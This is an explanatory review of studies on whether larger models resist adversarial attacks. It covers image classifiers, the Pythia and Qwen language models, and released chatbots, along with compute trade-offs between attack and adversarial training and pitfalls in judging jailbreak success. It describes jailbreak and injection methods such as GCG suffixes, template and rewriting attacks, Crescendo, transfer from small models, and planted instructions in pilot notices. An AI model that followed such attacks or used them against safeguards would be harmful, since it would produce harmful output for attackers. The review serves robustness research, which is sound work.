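The fitted model implies that parameters and pictures should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, developers should use roughly 9 times the parameters and 11 times the pictures. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data by this standard. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same compute, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million pictures and reached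 73.71%.

Their model predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. They estimate that humans perform at the same level. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), which studies adversarial training in language models of many sizes, summarises the two image studies as showing that scale alone is not a full solution.

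### Pictures that people also mislabel

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the ceiling came partly from the test. They showed three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had mislabelled. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or made it look like something else.

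The original label no longer fits these 727 pictures, so they are not really adversarial examples. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

If people labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the sample was only three people, all from the research team, and the ceiling is an extrapolation to about a billion times the compute used for the largest network trained. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against an attack designed to fool people.

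### Width, depth and training settings

A network can gain parameters by becoming deeper (more layers) or wider (more features computed in each layer). Doubling the width of a WideResNet roughly quadruples its parameters. For example, an 82-layer version has 20 million parameters at a widening factor of 4 and 79 million at a factor of 8.

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that increasing either width or depth improved robustness, and that the deeper of two networks with equal parameter counts could be more robust. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) varied width and depth separately in each of the three stages of a 34-layer WideResNet. Removing parameters from the last stage made the network more robust, and reducing that stage's width worked slightly better than reducing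 its depth.

*Robustness in deep learning* (2022), a theoretical analysis, finds that width improves robustness in networks with many more parameters than examples, while depth helps only for certain starting values of the parameters. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, because the theory concerns average sensitivity to alterations, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging one.

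Training settings that suit a small network may not suit a large one. In adversarial training, developers choose how strongly to penalise a network for changing its answer under attack. According to *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020), a penalty tuned on a small network can make a wider one less robust, and retuning it for every size takes a lot of time. A comparison that uses the same settings for every size may therefore underestimate how robust large networks can be.

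*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a similar case on ImageNet. The largest of three networks at first had a robust accuracy of 43.78%, lower than the medium network's 45.24%. After training against a stronger attack, the largest reached 47.60%. However, the two networks had by then been trained against different attacks, so the difference can't be attributed to size alone.

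### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 appears to be 74.97%, reported by Wu, Song and colleagues in the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They report an improvement of 3.9 points, but their comparison omits the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, over which the improvement is 1.3 points.

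Wu and colleagues also tested size and training time separately:

| Network | Passes through the training data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base size | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| Large size | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| Base size | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| Large size | 10,000 | 74.97% |

On the hardware used, each training step took about 3.3 times as long for the large network as for the base network. Switching to the large network therefore took about as much compute as training the base network three times as long, and gained 0.35 points less. That difference is too small to show that longer training is generally the better use of compute. The final result took about sixteen times the compute of the first.

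The leaderboard has hardly changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 network with 73.71% robust accuracy as first on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none published after 2024. On ImageNet, where the attacker may change each pixel by only half as much as on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy that Croce and colleagues list is 59.68%.

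*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a much larger benefit from size. Across a range of image models, the average attack success rate falls by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for a small model to under 15% for the largest. But the "attacks" are random noise, masks, pasted objects and other general distortions, not changes calculated to fool a particular network. Resistance to such distortions is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Croce and colleagues list at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack still correctly labels 73.46% of pictures with common distortions such as fog.

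## Pythia and Qwen models attacked at many sizes

Pythia is a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained them all with the same procedure on the same 300 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). The models differ in little besides size, so they allow a cleaner test of the effect of size than most image classifiers do. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked all ten in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*. The final version, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, presented at a conference in 2025, adds Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

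The Qwen2.5 models are much more capable but harder to compare across sizes. Alibaba has not released their training data, and it trained them further in several stages. The researchers estimate that the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned from 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones from about 10.5 trillion, so size may not be the only reason a small and a large Qwen model differ in robustness.

### Seven tasks and three attacks

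In six of the seven tasks, the model assigns one of two labels, which makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that predicts a label. After this change, the Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each model on 20,000 examples of the task.

The seventh task, StrongREJECT, uses the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which are supposed to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether they answer them.

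| Task | What the model must do | Accuracy without an attack, smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Recognise spam emails | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Tell whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | Pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | Pick the more harmless of two chatbot conversations | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Check whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
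| WordLength | Tell which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| StrongREJECT (Qwen only) | Refuse harmful requests | 55.6% | 98.1% |

An attack counts as a success only if the model handled the same input correctly beforehand. The smallest Pythia model gets about 41% of the Harmless examples wrong even without an attack. Counting those errors would make it look vulnerable when it is only bad at the task. The robust accuracy of image classifiers does count such errors, so it mixes ability at the task with resistance to attack.

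Under this rule, models of different sizes are attacked on different inputs. The 0.5-billion Qwen model refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests, so the researchers could attack it only on those. They may well be the most blatant requests, which even a weak model refuses. If so, the attack's success rate against the small model is lower than it would be on the full set, and the study underestimates the benefit of size on this task.

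All three attacks add a short, usually meaningless string to the end of the input. RandomToken tries random strings until one works. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's parameters to work out which changes to the string will most increase the model's error. BEAST doesn't need the parameters; it builds the string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates.

The researchers varied the attack strength by task, running GCG for ten search steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch but only two on the others. With enough steps, GCG succeeds against nearly every model on nearly every input, and differences between sizes disappear. The success rates can therefore be compared between sizes on one task, but not between tasks.

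### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no difference. Anyone who tested only IMDB would have concluded that size gives strong protection.

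The results for Qwen were also mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The differences between sizes were generally smaller than for Pythia. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* suggests this is because the Qwen models cover a narrower range of sizes and because even the small ones were trained on a huge amount of text, much of it written by larger models.

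The refusal task had the clearest trend, with each larger Qwen model harder to attack. The chat models in this task were the only ones in the comparison with safety training. Larger models may learn more from that training, so the trend may reflect both size and training.

In the 2024 version, the researchers concluded overall that larger models tended to be modestly more robust on most tasks, although the effect was unreliable. In the 2025 version, which added the Qwen results, they concluded that larger models were not consistently more robust. The added results probably explain part of the change.

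### Attack effort and success

Success rates at a single attack strength are hard to interpret, so the researchers also measured how success grows with the attacker's computation. The relationship was much smoother than the one between success and model size. For an attack that uses an amount of computation κ and succeeds with probability *p*, it was roughly

p/(1 − p) = c × κ^a,

where c and a are constants for each model. The left side is the odds of success, so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance. A small a means that extra computation gains the attacker little.

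Suppose an attacker succeeds 2% of the time against two models and then uses 100 times as much compute on each. If a is 0.5, the odds rise tenfold and the success rate reaches 17%. If a is 0.3, the odds rise about fourfold and the success rate reaches only 7.5%.

When Howe and colleagues attacked Pythia models with GCG, extra computation generally helped the attack less against larger models on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless. Model size made little difference to this gain on PasswordMatch and WordLength. With BEAST, the trend on Spam reversed, and extra computation helped more against larger models.

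They measured the attacker's computation as a share of the computation used in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A larger model takes more computation to run, so each step of an attack on it does too. Dividing by the pretraining computation removes this effect and leaves only the additional resistance, if there is any.

Running a model takes roughly 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes roughly 6. One step of GCG on a 300-token input runs the model on 128 candidate strings and makes one training-style pass, which comes to (128 × 2 + 6) × 300 = 78,600 operations per parameter. Pretraining on 300 billion tokens took 6 × 300 billion = 1.8 trillion operations per parameter. An attack of 128 steps therefore uses about 5.6 millionths of the pretraining computation, whatever the size of the Pythia model. The same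 attack takes about 1,500 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest.

These shares are not comparable between the two families. A Qwen model pretrained on 10.5 trillion tokens received 35 times as much pretraining as a Pythia model of the same size, so the same attack makes up a share 1/35 as large.

### Fewer rounds, more computation

The researchers then gave the models adversarial training in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 new examples and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some normal and some from the pool, favoring attacked examples that were recent or difficult for the model. They increased the attack from 8 steps of GCG to 64 over the course of training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working.

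The training was very effective against the attack it used. Before training, a 12-step GCG attack on Spam succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the Pythia models. After five rounds, it succeeded less than 10% of the time against all of them, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest models tested. The models did not lose accuracy on normal inputs.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, which means they learned more from each example. But the computation per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The smallest model got 60 rounds and the largest got 5, but those 5 rounds took more than 100 times as much computation. With the same amount of computation, smaller models became more robust than larger ones.

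The source of the attacked examples determines which kind of efficiency matters. If people have to write them, a developer may have only a few thousand, and a large model will make better use of them. If a program can generate as many as the developer wants, computation is the main constraint and the small model has the advantage.

Adversarial training also improved robustness with much less computation than increasing model size did. On IMDB, the task on which size helped Pythia most, Howe and colleagues report that a larger model reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 99% to 15%. In another of their tests, adversarial training that used less than 2% of the pretraining computation reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to 2%, though the two attacks were not equally strong.

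### Attack text in other positions

Real attackers can use a different attack from the one a model trained against, most simply by searching for longer. Training against at most 64 steps of GCG also made models of every size more robust to 128 steps. Larger Pythia models kept their advantage, while Qwen models of different sizes performed about equally.

Training against random strings gave little protection against GCG. Only one model in two tasks ended with a GCG success rate below 50%. Small models gained more than large ones from this training. The researchers suspect that small models use simple rules to recognise an attack, so they benefit just from seeing many examples with unexpected text at the end.

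Size mattered most when the attacker moved the string. In training, the string always came at the end of the text, so a model could learn to ignore the last ten tokens. To check for this, the researchers put the string 90% of the way through the text. Larger models kept improving against this attack as training continued, but some of the smallest stopped improving, and on IMDB the smallest became worse.

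The difficulty of the task also affected the result. In both families, the defence of models with about half a billion parameters transferred to the new position on Spam, but the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's defence did not transfer on Harmless, which is a much harder task.

When the researchers put the string at the start of the text, in a test on IMDB with Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, the defence did not transfer at any size. An attacker who controls the whole input can put the string where the defence is weakest, so the larger models' advantage near the end of the text would not help. It might help if the attacker controls only part of the input, such as a comment near the bottom of a web page.

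### The offence–defence chart

To compare attack with defense, the researchers plotted the computation GCG needs, per input, to reach a 2% success rate (vertical axis) against the computation used for adversarial training (horizontal axis). Both axes are logarithmic and show computation as a share of pretraining computation. Each model size has its own line.

A straight line on such a chart means that

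attacker's cost = k × (defender's cost)^m,

where m is the slope of the line and k sets its height. If m is 1, a defender who doubles the spending on adversarial training forces the attacker to double too. If m is below 1, the attacker can keep the same success rate with a smaller increase. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the slope was below 1 for every size of model.

The following invented example uses a slope of 0.6 and measures computation in millionths of the amount used in pretraining. The defender starts with 1,000 units, or 0.1% of pretraining, and the attacker needs 1 unit per input. Both then increase their computation by the same factor.

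| Defender's spending | Attacker's spending | Attacker's cost for 2% success | Spending ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 16 |

If the attacker and defender both double their computation, the attacker has 1.3 times as much as a 2% success rate requires, so the success rate rises above 2%. After both increase their computation a thousandfold, the attacker has 16 times as much as a 2% success rate requires. If the constant a from the formula for attack effort is 0.5, the odds of success are then four times as high, and the success rate is about 7.5%.

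The height of the lines is more encouraging for the defender, because it rises with model size. For the same relative amount of adversarial training, an attacker needs a larger share of pretraining compute to attack a larger model. If this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could take more compute than adversarially training it. This is what the researchers mean when they write that defence might have the advantage "in the long run".

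How long that takes depends on how fast the lines rise. In the example, the attacker's cost would have to rise from 1 unit to 1,000 to match the defender's. If it tripled with every tenfold increase in model size, it would reach 1,000 after about 6.3 such increases, because 3^6.3 is about 1,000. Starting from 6.7 billion parameters, the largest size in the Spam chart, the model would have to grow to about 13 quadrillion. If the cost instead rose tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, 6.7 trillion parameters would be enough.

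The defender could also lose this lead by doing more adversarial training. Suppose a model is so large that 1,000 units of compute for adversarial training force the attacker to use 1,000 units as well. With a slope of 0.6, raising the defender's compute to 10,000 units would raise the attacker's to only about 4,000. The attack would need more compute than before, but once again less than the defence.

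The chart also compares compute spent once with compute spent on every input. The defender runs adversarial training once, and it protects every copy of the model against every attacker. The attacker spends compute on each input and, at a 2% success rate, has to try about fifty inputs for every success. In the example, the attacker spends 50 units per success, still far below the defender's 1,000. But if a thousand people attack the same model and each succeeds once, together they spend 50,000 units.

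### Reasons to doubt the long-run forecast

The earlier version of the study, which used a target of 5% success instead of 2%, had less hopeful results. On IMDB, the slope was below 1 and size had little effect on it. On Spam, the slope was about 1 for the smaller models and possibly lower for the larger ones. If the slope does fall as models grow, it would offset some of the benefit of the higher lines. In 2024, Howe and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone would not be enough, even for larger models.

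The researchers also acknowledge that they measured trends rather than actual prices, so the chart does not show whether a hundredfold increase in cost would deter attackers. An increase from one cent to a dollar would deter almost nobody, while one from $10,000 to $1 million would deter many people.

Most of the study concerns classifiers, not chatbots. The researchers expected the results to be relevant to chatbots because a developer can always filter a chatbot's answers with a harmfulness classifier. But that classifier would have to withstand every way of disguising a harmful answer, and the chart covers only one kind of attack.

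Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared different kinds of attack on the chat versions of Qwen2.5. They used 200 harmful requests and allowed up to ten tries at each. One attack was GCG. Another, called JailBroken, disguises the request with ready-made templates, such as a role-play, and needs no search. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, that each attack needed to succeed on half the requests:

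| Model | GCG: computation | GCG: success within ten tries | Templates: computation | Templates: success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

GCG used 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Much of this increase comes from the model's size alone, because the largest has about 15 times as many parameters and each step of the attack would take about 15 times as much computation even if size gave no protection. The totals also include the computation used by the model that judged the answers. That model is the same size in every test, so including it makes the differences look smaller than they are.

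The success rates, which avoid both problems, show that size gave some protection against GCG but very little against the templates. A third attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest model and 97% against the largest. An attacker facing the 7-billion model would therefore use one of the methods that take less effort, and the increasing effort GCG requires would not matter much. The offence–defence chart has no line for attacks of this kind.

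Ehghaghi and colleagues also found large differences between models of the same size. They tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, after successive stages of training. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after the first stage of instruction training and 54% after the last. This 23-point rise is larger than the 8-point difference between the Qwen models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so later training can reduce robustness by more than a doubling of size increases it.

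Training against one kind of attack can make another more effective. Alibaba produced a version of its 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with extra safety training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language. This training cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but raised that of GCG from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the natural-language prompts used in training and the odd strings that GCG produces. The result resembles that for the Pythia models when the attack text moved to the start, except that here the training made the model more vulnerable to the other attack.

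### Other models and cheaper training

Howe and colleagues expected their findings to extend to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a family of reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, but one attack, which inserts a sentence into the text, succeeded more often as the models grew. The effect of size was similarly inconsistent in the Pythia classifiers before adversarial training.

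*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more favourable trend across 21 pretrained language models, including Pythia. The models had to learn tasks from examples in the prompt, some of which an attacker had altered, and models with greater capacity generally tolerated more alteration. However, capacity here mainly means the width of one internal component, not the parameter count, and a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 7-billion one (0.60 against 0.57 on the study's scale of tolerated alteration).

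Ability also explains part of this trend. Models with less than 70% accuracy on unaltered prompts, including the small Pythia models, had almost no robustness by this measure, whatever their capacity. A model that cannot learn the task from good examples has little accuracy for an attack to reduce. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack.

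Adversarial training that takes less computation could change the balance between attack and defense without larger models. Much of the computation goes into searching for attack strings. Newer "continuous" methods avoid this search by altering the numbers that represent words inside the model, instead of the words themselves. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to the hardest altered examples. The method substantially reduced attack success rates while using about as much computation as earlier continuous methods. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better trade-off between robustness and computation for classifiers built from language models, using a method that doesn't train all the parameters.

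On the offence–defence chart, more efficient training moves the lines to the left. If a new method gave the same protection with a hundredth of the computation, a defender who kept using the same amount would benefit as if they had used a hundred times more. With a slope of 0.6, the attacker would then need 100^0.6, or about 16, times as much computation. The slope would not change, so the attacker would still gain whenever both sides increased their computation by the same factor.

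Attackers can reduce the compute they need too. The chart applies to attackers who search for the string on the model they want to break, so the search takes more compute as that model grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead ran the search on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tried the resulting strings on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each step of the search took roughly a sixteenth of the compute it would have taken on the larger model. The strings worked on 15% of the requests, and further searching on the small model did not raise that rate much.

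## Parameter counts and jailbreak rates across released language models

The Pythia models differ in little besides size, but most chatbots don't come in a series like that. To find out whether larger chatbots are safer, researchers usually attack finished models from several developers in the same way and compare the success rates with the parameter counts. This covers many more models, including much larger ones, but the models also differ in age, training data and safety training.

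### Human attackers and HarmBench

An early comparison used Anthropic's own models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to try to get harmful answers from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size there were four types of model:

- a plain language model
- the same model with examples of good behaviour in its prompt
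- a model that wrote 16 answers, of which the attacker saw only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained to get high ratings from that scoring model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)

By the scoring model's ratings, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. But RLHF trained those models to do well on these same ratings, so part of the trend may come from larger models learning better how to get high ratings. The attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any type, but those ratings were noisy. When other people rated a sample of the conversations, agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

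*HarmBench* (2024) tested 33 models and defences with 18 attack methods, and reported no correlation between size and robustness within six model families. The table shows its results for PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request:

| Family | 7 billion | 13–14 billion | 70–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Baichuan 2 | 37.3% | 52.3% | – |
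| Koala | 49.0% | 52.8% | – |
| Qwen | 50.2% | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| Vicuna | 53.5% | 47.5% | – |
| Orca 2 | 57.3% | 55.8% | – |

Jailbreak rates differ much more between model families than within them, which suggests that training matters more than size. But four of the six families had only two sizes, and the larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller. A modest effect of size would be hard to detect over such a narrow range.

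### Fifty-nine small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Wang, He and colleagues tested 59 models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The models came from 15 families and had 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers attacked them using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, one of which was to ask the question directly.

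The study measured the effect of size with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the models' order by size with their order by attack success. It is +1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A positive ρ here means that larger models tended to be easier to attack.

Averaged over all attacks, the correlation (ρ) was +0.11 (p = 0.51), and one at least this strong would turn up by chance about half the time. The correlation was clearer for two attacks that consist mostly of readable text. It was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak templates that people wrote, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which adds a string found by search to an elaborate template. Wang and colleagues ran 65 such tests, of which about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance, but these two results remained significant after they corrected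 for that.

The StableLM 2 chat models show that the effect of size can depend on the attack. The larger one, with 12 billion parameters, was used for comparison and was not among the main 59 models.

| Attack | 1.6 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 75.7% | 18.6% |
| GCG | 68.6% | 58.6% |
| PAIR | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| AutoDAN | 65.7% | 85.7% |
| SimpleAdaptive | 80.0% | 94.3% |

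The larger model refused most plain requests but complied more often with the two template attacks. Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that larger models reason and follow instructions better, so they can interpret a long, disguised request that a small model would misunderstand. As support, they found that the model families most resistant to complicated attacks also gave the least relevant answers to them. MobiLlama, which has half a billion parameters, answered 52.9% of plain harmful requests but complied with only 1.4% of Crescendo attacks, which start with harmless conversation and steer it step by step towards the harmful request.

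This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't test it. Wang and colleagues compared models that already existed, and they call their analysis of causes "largely observational". Researchers could test the explanation by putting harmless requests into the same templates. If small models lost track of those too, poor comprehension would be the likely reason for their low jailbreak rates.

Models trained on more tokens were better at resisting plain requests (ρ = −0.49) and PEZ, an attack that adds odd strings (−0.52), but not Crescendo (+0.14) or SimpleAdaptive (+0.15). Wang and colleagues suggest that training on more text makes a model less susceptible to unusual input. Alternatively, developers may give newer models both more training text and better safety training, so that the token count partly reflects a model's age.

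### How strong a correlation seven models need

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 prompts to seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The correlation between size and jailbreak rate was ρ = −0.64, which would mean that larger models are considerably safer, but the p-value was 0.12, and they concluded that size does not significantly predict robustness.

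That is accurate as a statement about the test, but seven models could hardly have given any other result. The usual test calculates

t = ρ × √((*n* − 2)/(1 − ρ²)),

where *n* is the number of models. With seven models, *t* must be above 2.57 or below −2.57 to reach the 5% level. Solving for ρ gives the weakest correlation that would count as significant:

| Number of models | Weakest significant correlation, + or − |
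|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 59 | 0.26 |

The formula is approximate for so few models, and counting the possible orderings exactly raises the first figure to about 0.79. With ten models, a correlation of −0.64 would have been only just significant. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the seven-model result runs from −0.9 to +0.2, so the data are compatible with anything from a very strong protective effect of size to a slight harmful one.

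The result also depends on what counts as harmful. Microsoft's Phi-4, the largest of the seven models tested, also judged the answers. Niloy and Rahaman counted an answer as a success if Phi-4 called it harmful or partly harmful, and most successes were only partly harmful. If only fully harmful answers count, ρ changes from −0.64 to about +0.32.

Their second judge looked for standard refusal phrases but recognised "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. Llama 3.1 wrote 49 of them. Its attack success rate was 40.8% under this judge, the highest of the seven models, but 18.4% when Phi-4 was the judge, the second lowest.

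Keyword judges can be wrong by far more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training text. The average success rate on three models was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% when a language model scored the answers.

For prompt injection, *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) reports a flatter pattern. Its seven models had 8 to 120 billion parameters and read notices to pilots that contained planted instructions. Success rates ranged from 52.9% to 63.9% and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Each rate has a margin of error of about eight points, which could hide a small trend, but a drop like the one for plain requests in the StableLM table would have been obvious.

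### Percentage points and log-odds

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models over a much wider range, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests, followed by the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. Nine of the models are shown here:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain | In a template | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
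|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 |
| Mixtral | 47 | 6.0% | 41.0% | 35.0 | 2.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 |
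| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 1.8% | 12.0% | 10.2 | 2.01 |

The templates raised jailbreak rates by far more percentage points in small models than in large ones, but the increase in log-odds was similar for all twelve models, between 1.7 and 2.9.

The log-odds of a success rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Adding 2.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^2.3, or about 10. For two models that start at 2% and 30%, the same increase works out as follows:

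| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 2% | 30% |
| Starting odds | 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 | 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 |
| Odds after the increase | 0.204 | 4.29 |
| New rate, odds/(1 + odds) | 17% | 81% |
| Rise in points | 15 | 51 |
| New rate ÷ old rate | 8.5 | 2.7 |

The weak model's jailbreak rate rises more in percentage points, while the strong model's rises more as a ratio of the new rate to the old. The odds rise tenfold for both. Judged by odds, large models had no special resistance to templates and did better mainly because they already refused more of the plain requests.

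The right scale depends on the question. A company that expects a thousand attacks would get about 510 more harmful answers from the weak model and 150 more from the strong one, so it needs percentage points. Log-odds are more useful for asking whether an attack works differently on large models.

### Judge errors at low rates

Small errors by the judge matter most when success is rare. The 1.8% rate for plain requests to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 comes from about 7 of 400 answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, about 4 of those 7 would be mistakes.

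Pal corrected for this with a standard formula:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*),

where *s* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Pal did not know these values for the answers in the study and assumed 90% and 1%. For the 72-billion model, the rate for plain requests then falls from 1.8% to 0.9%, while the rate with templates barely changes, from 12.6% to 13.0%. The rise in log-odds goes from 2.06 to 2.80.

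Before the correction, the average rise was 0.33 higher for the six small models than for the six large ones, and afterwards the difference was 0.03. If the judge's false-positive rate, *f*, were above about 1.8%, its mistakes alone could explain the lowest rates, and no rise could be calculated. Judges of this kind have wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless answers in another dataset, though plain refusals are probably easier to judge than the answers there. Pal therefore treats the extra effect on small models as weak evidence.

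The decline in jailbreak success with size is better supported. Small models gave many confused answers, up to 31% for the smallest Qwen, and the judge may have counted some of them as successes. Even after Pal subtracted all the confused answers from the success rates, the small models other than Phi-3.5-mini averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones.

The two groups also differed in ways other than size. Pal compressed the small models by rounding each parameter to 4 bits and ran them on a free online processor. The large models ran on commercial services, which may add their own filters. The models also used different settings for randomness. Pal did not run any model both ways, which would have shown how much these differences mattered.

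### One pair of models, two opposite trends

Wang and colleagues and Pal both tested the two small Llama 3.2 models:

| Test | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, plain requests | 21.4% | 27.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, human-written templates | 7.4% | 16.9% |
| Pal, plain requests | 16.0% | 10.6% |
| Pal, published templates | 65.6% | 53.8% |

The larger model is easier to attack in one study and harder in the other. Wang and colleagues found a difference of only four questions out of 70 on plain requests, but their difference for templates is harder to dismiss. The two studies used different requests, templates and judges. Wang and colleagues turned off random sampling, while Pal left it on for these models.

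Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must stand for comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Violating the first condition, they say, is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another in a trial. Each study treated its two Llama models alike, so neither comparison fails so plainly. But "success against templates" means something different in each study, and its relationship to size may differ too.

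### Family, age, training and ability

Even accurate rates show only which models are more vulnerable, not whether size is the reason. Take four invented models from two developers:

| Developer | Parameters (billions) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% |
| A | 8 | 15% |
| B | 14 | 50% |
| B | 70 | 40% |

Each developer's larger model has a lower jailbreak rate than its smaller one. Across all four models, though, parameter count and jailbreak rate are positively correlated (ρ = +0.6), because developer B builds bigger models and does less safety training.

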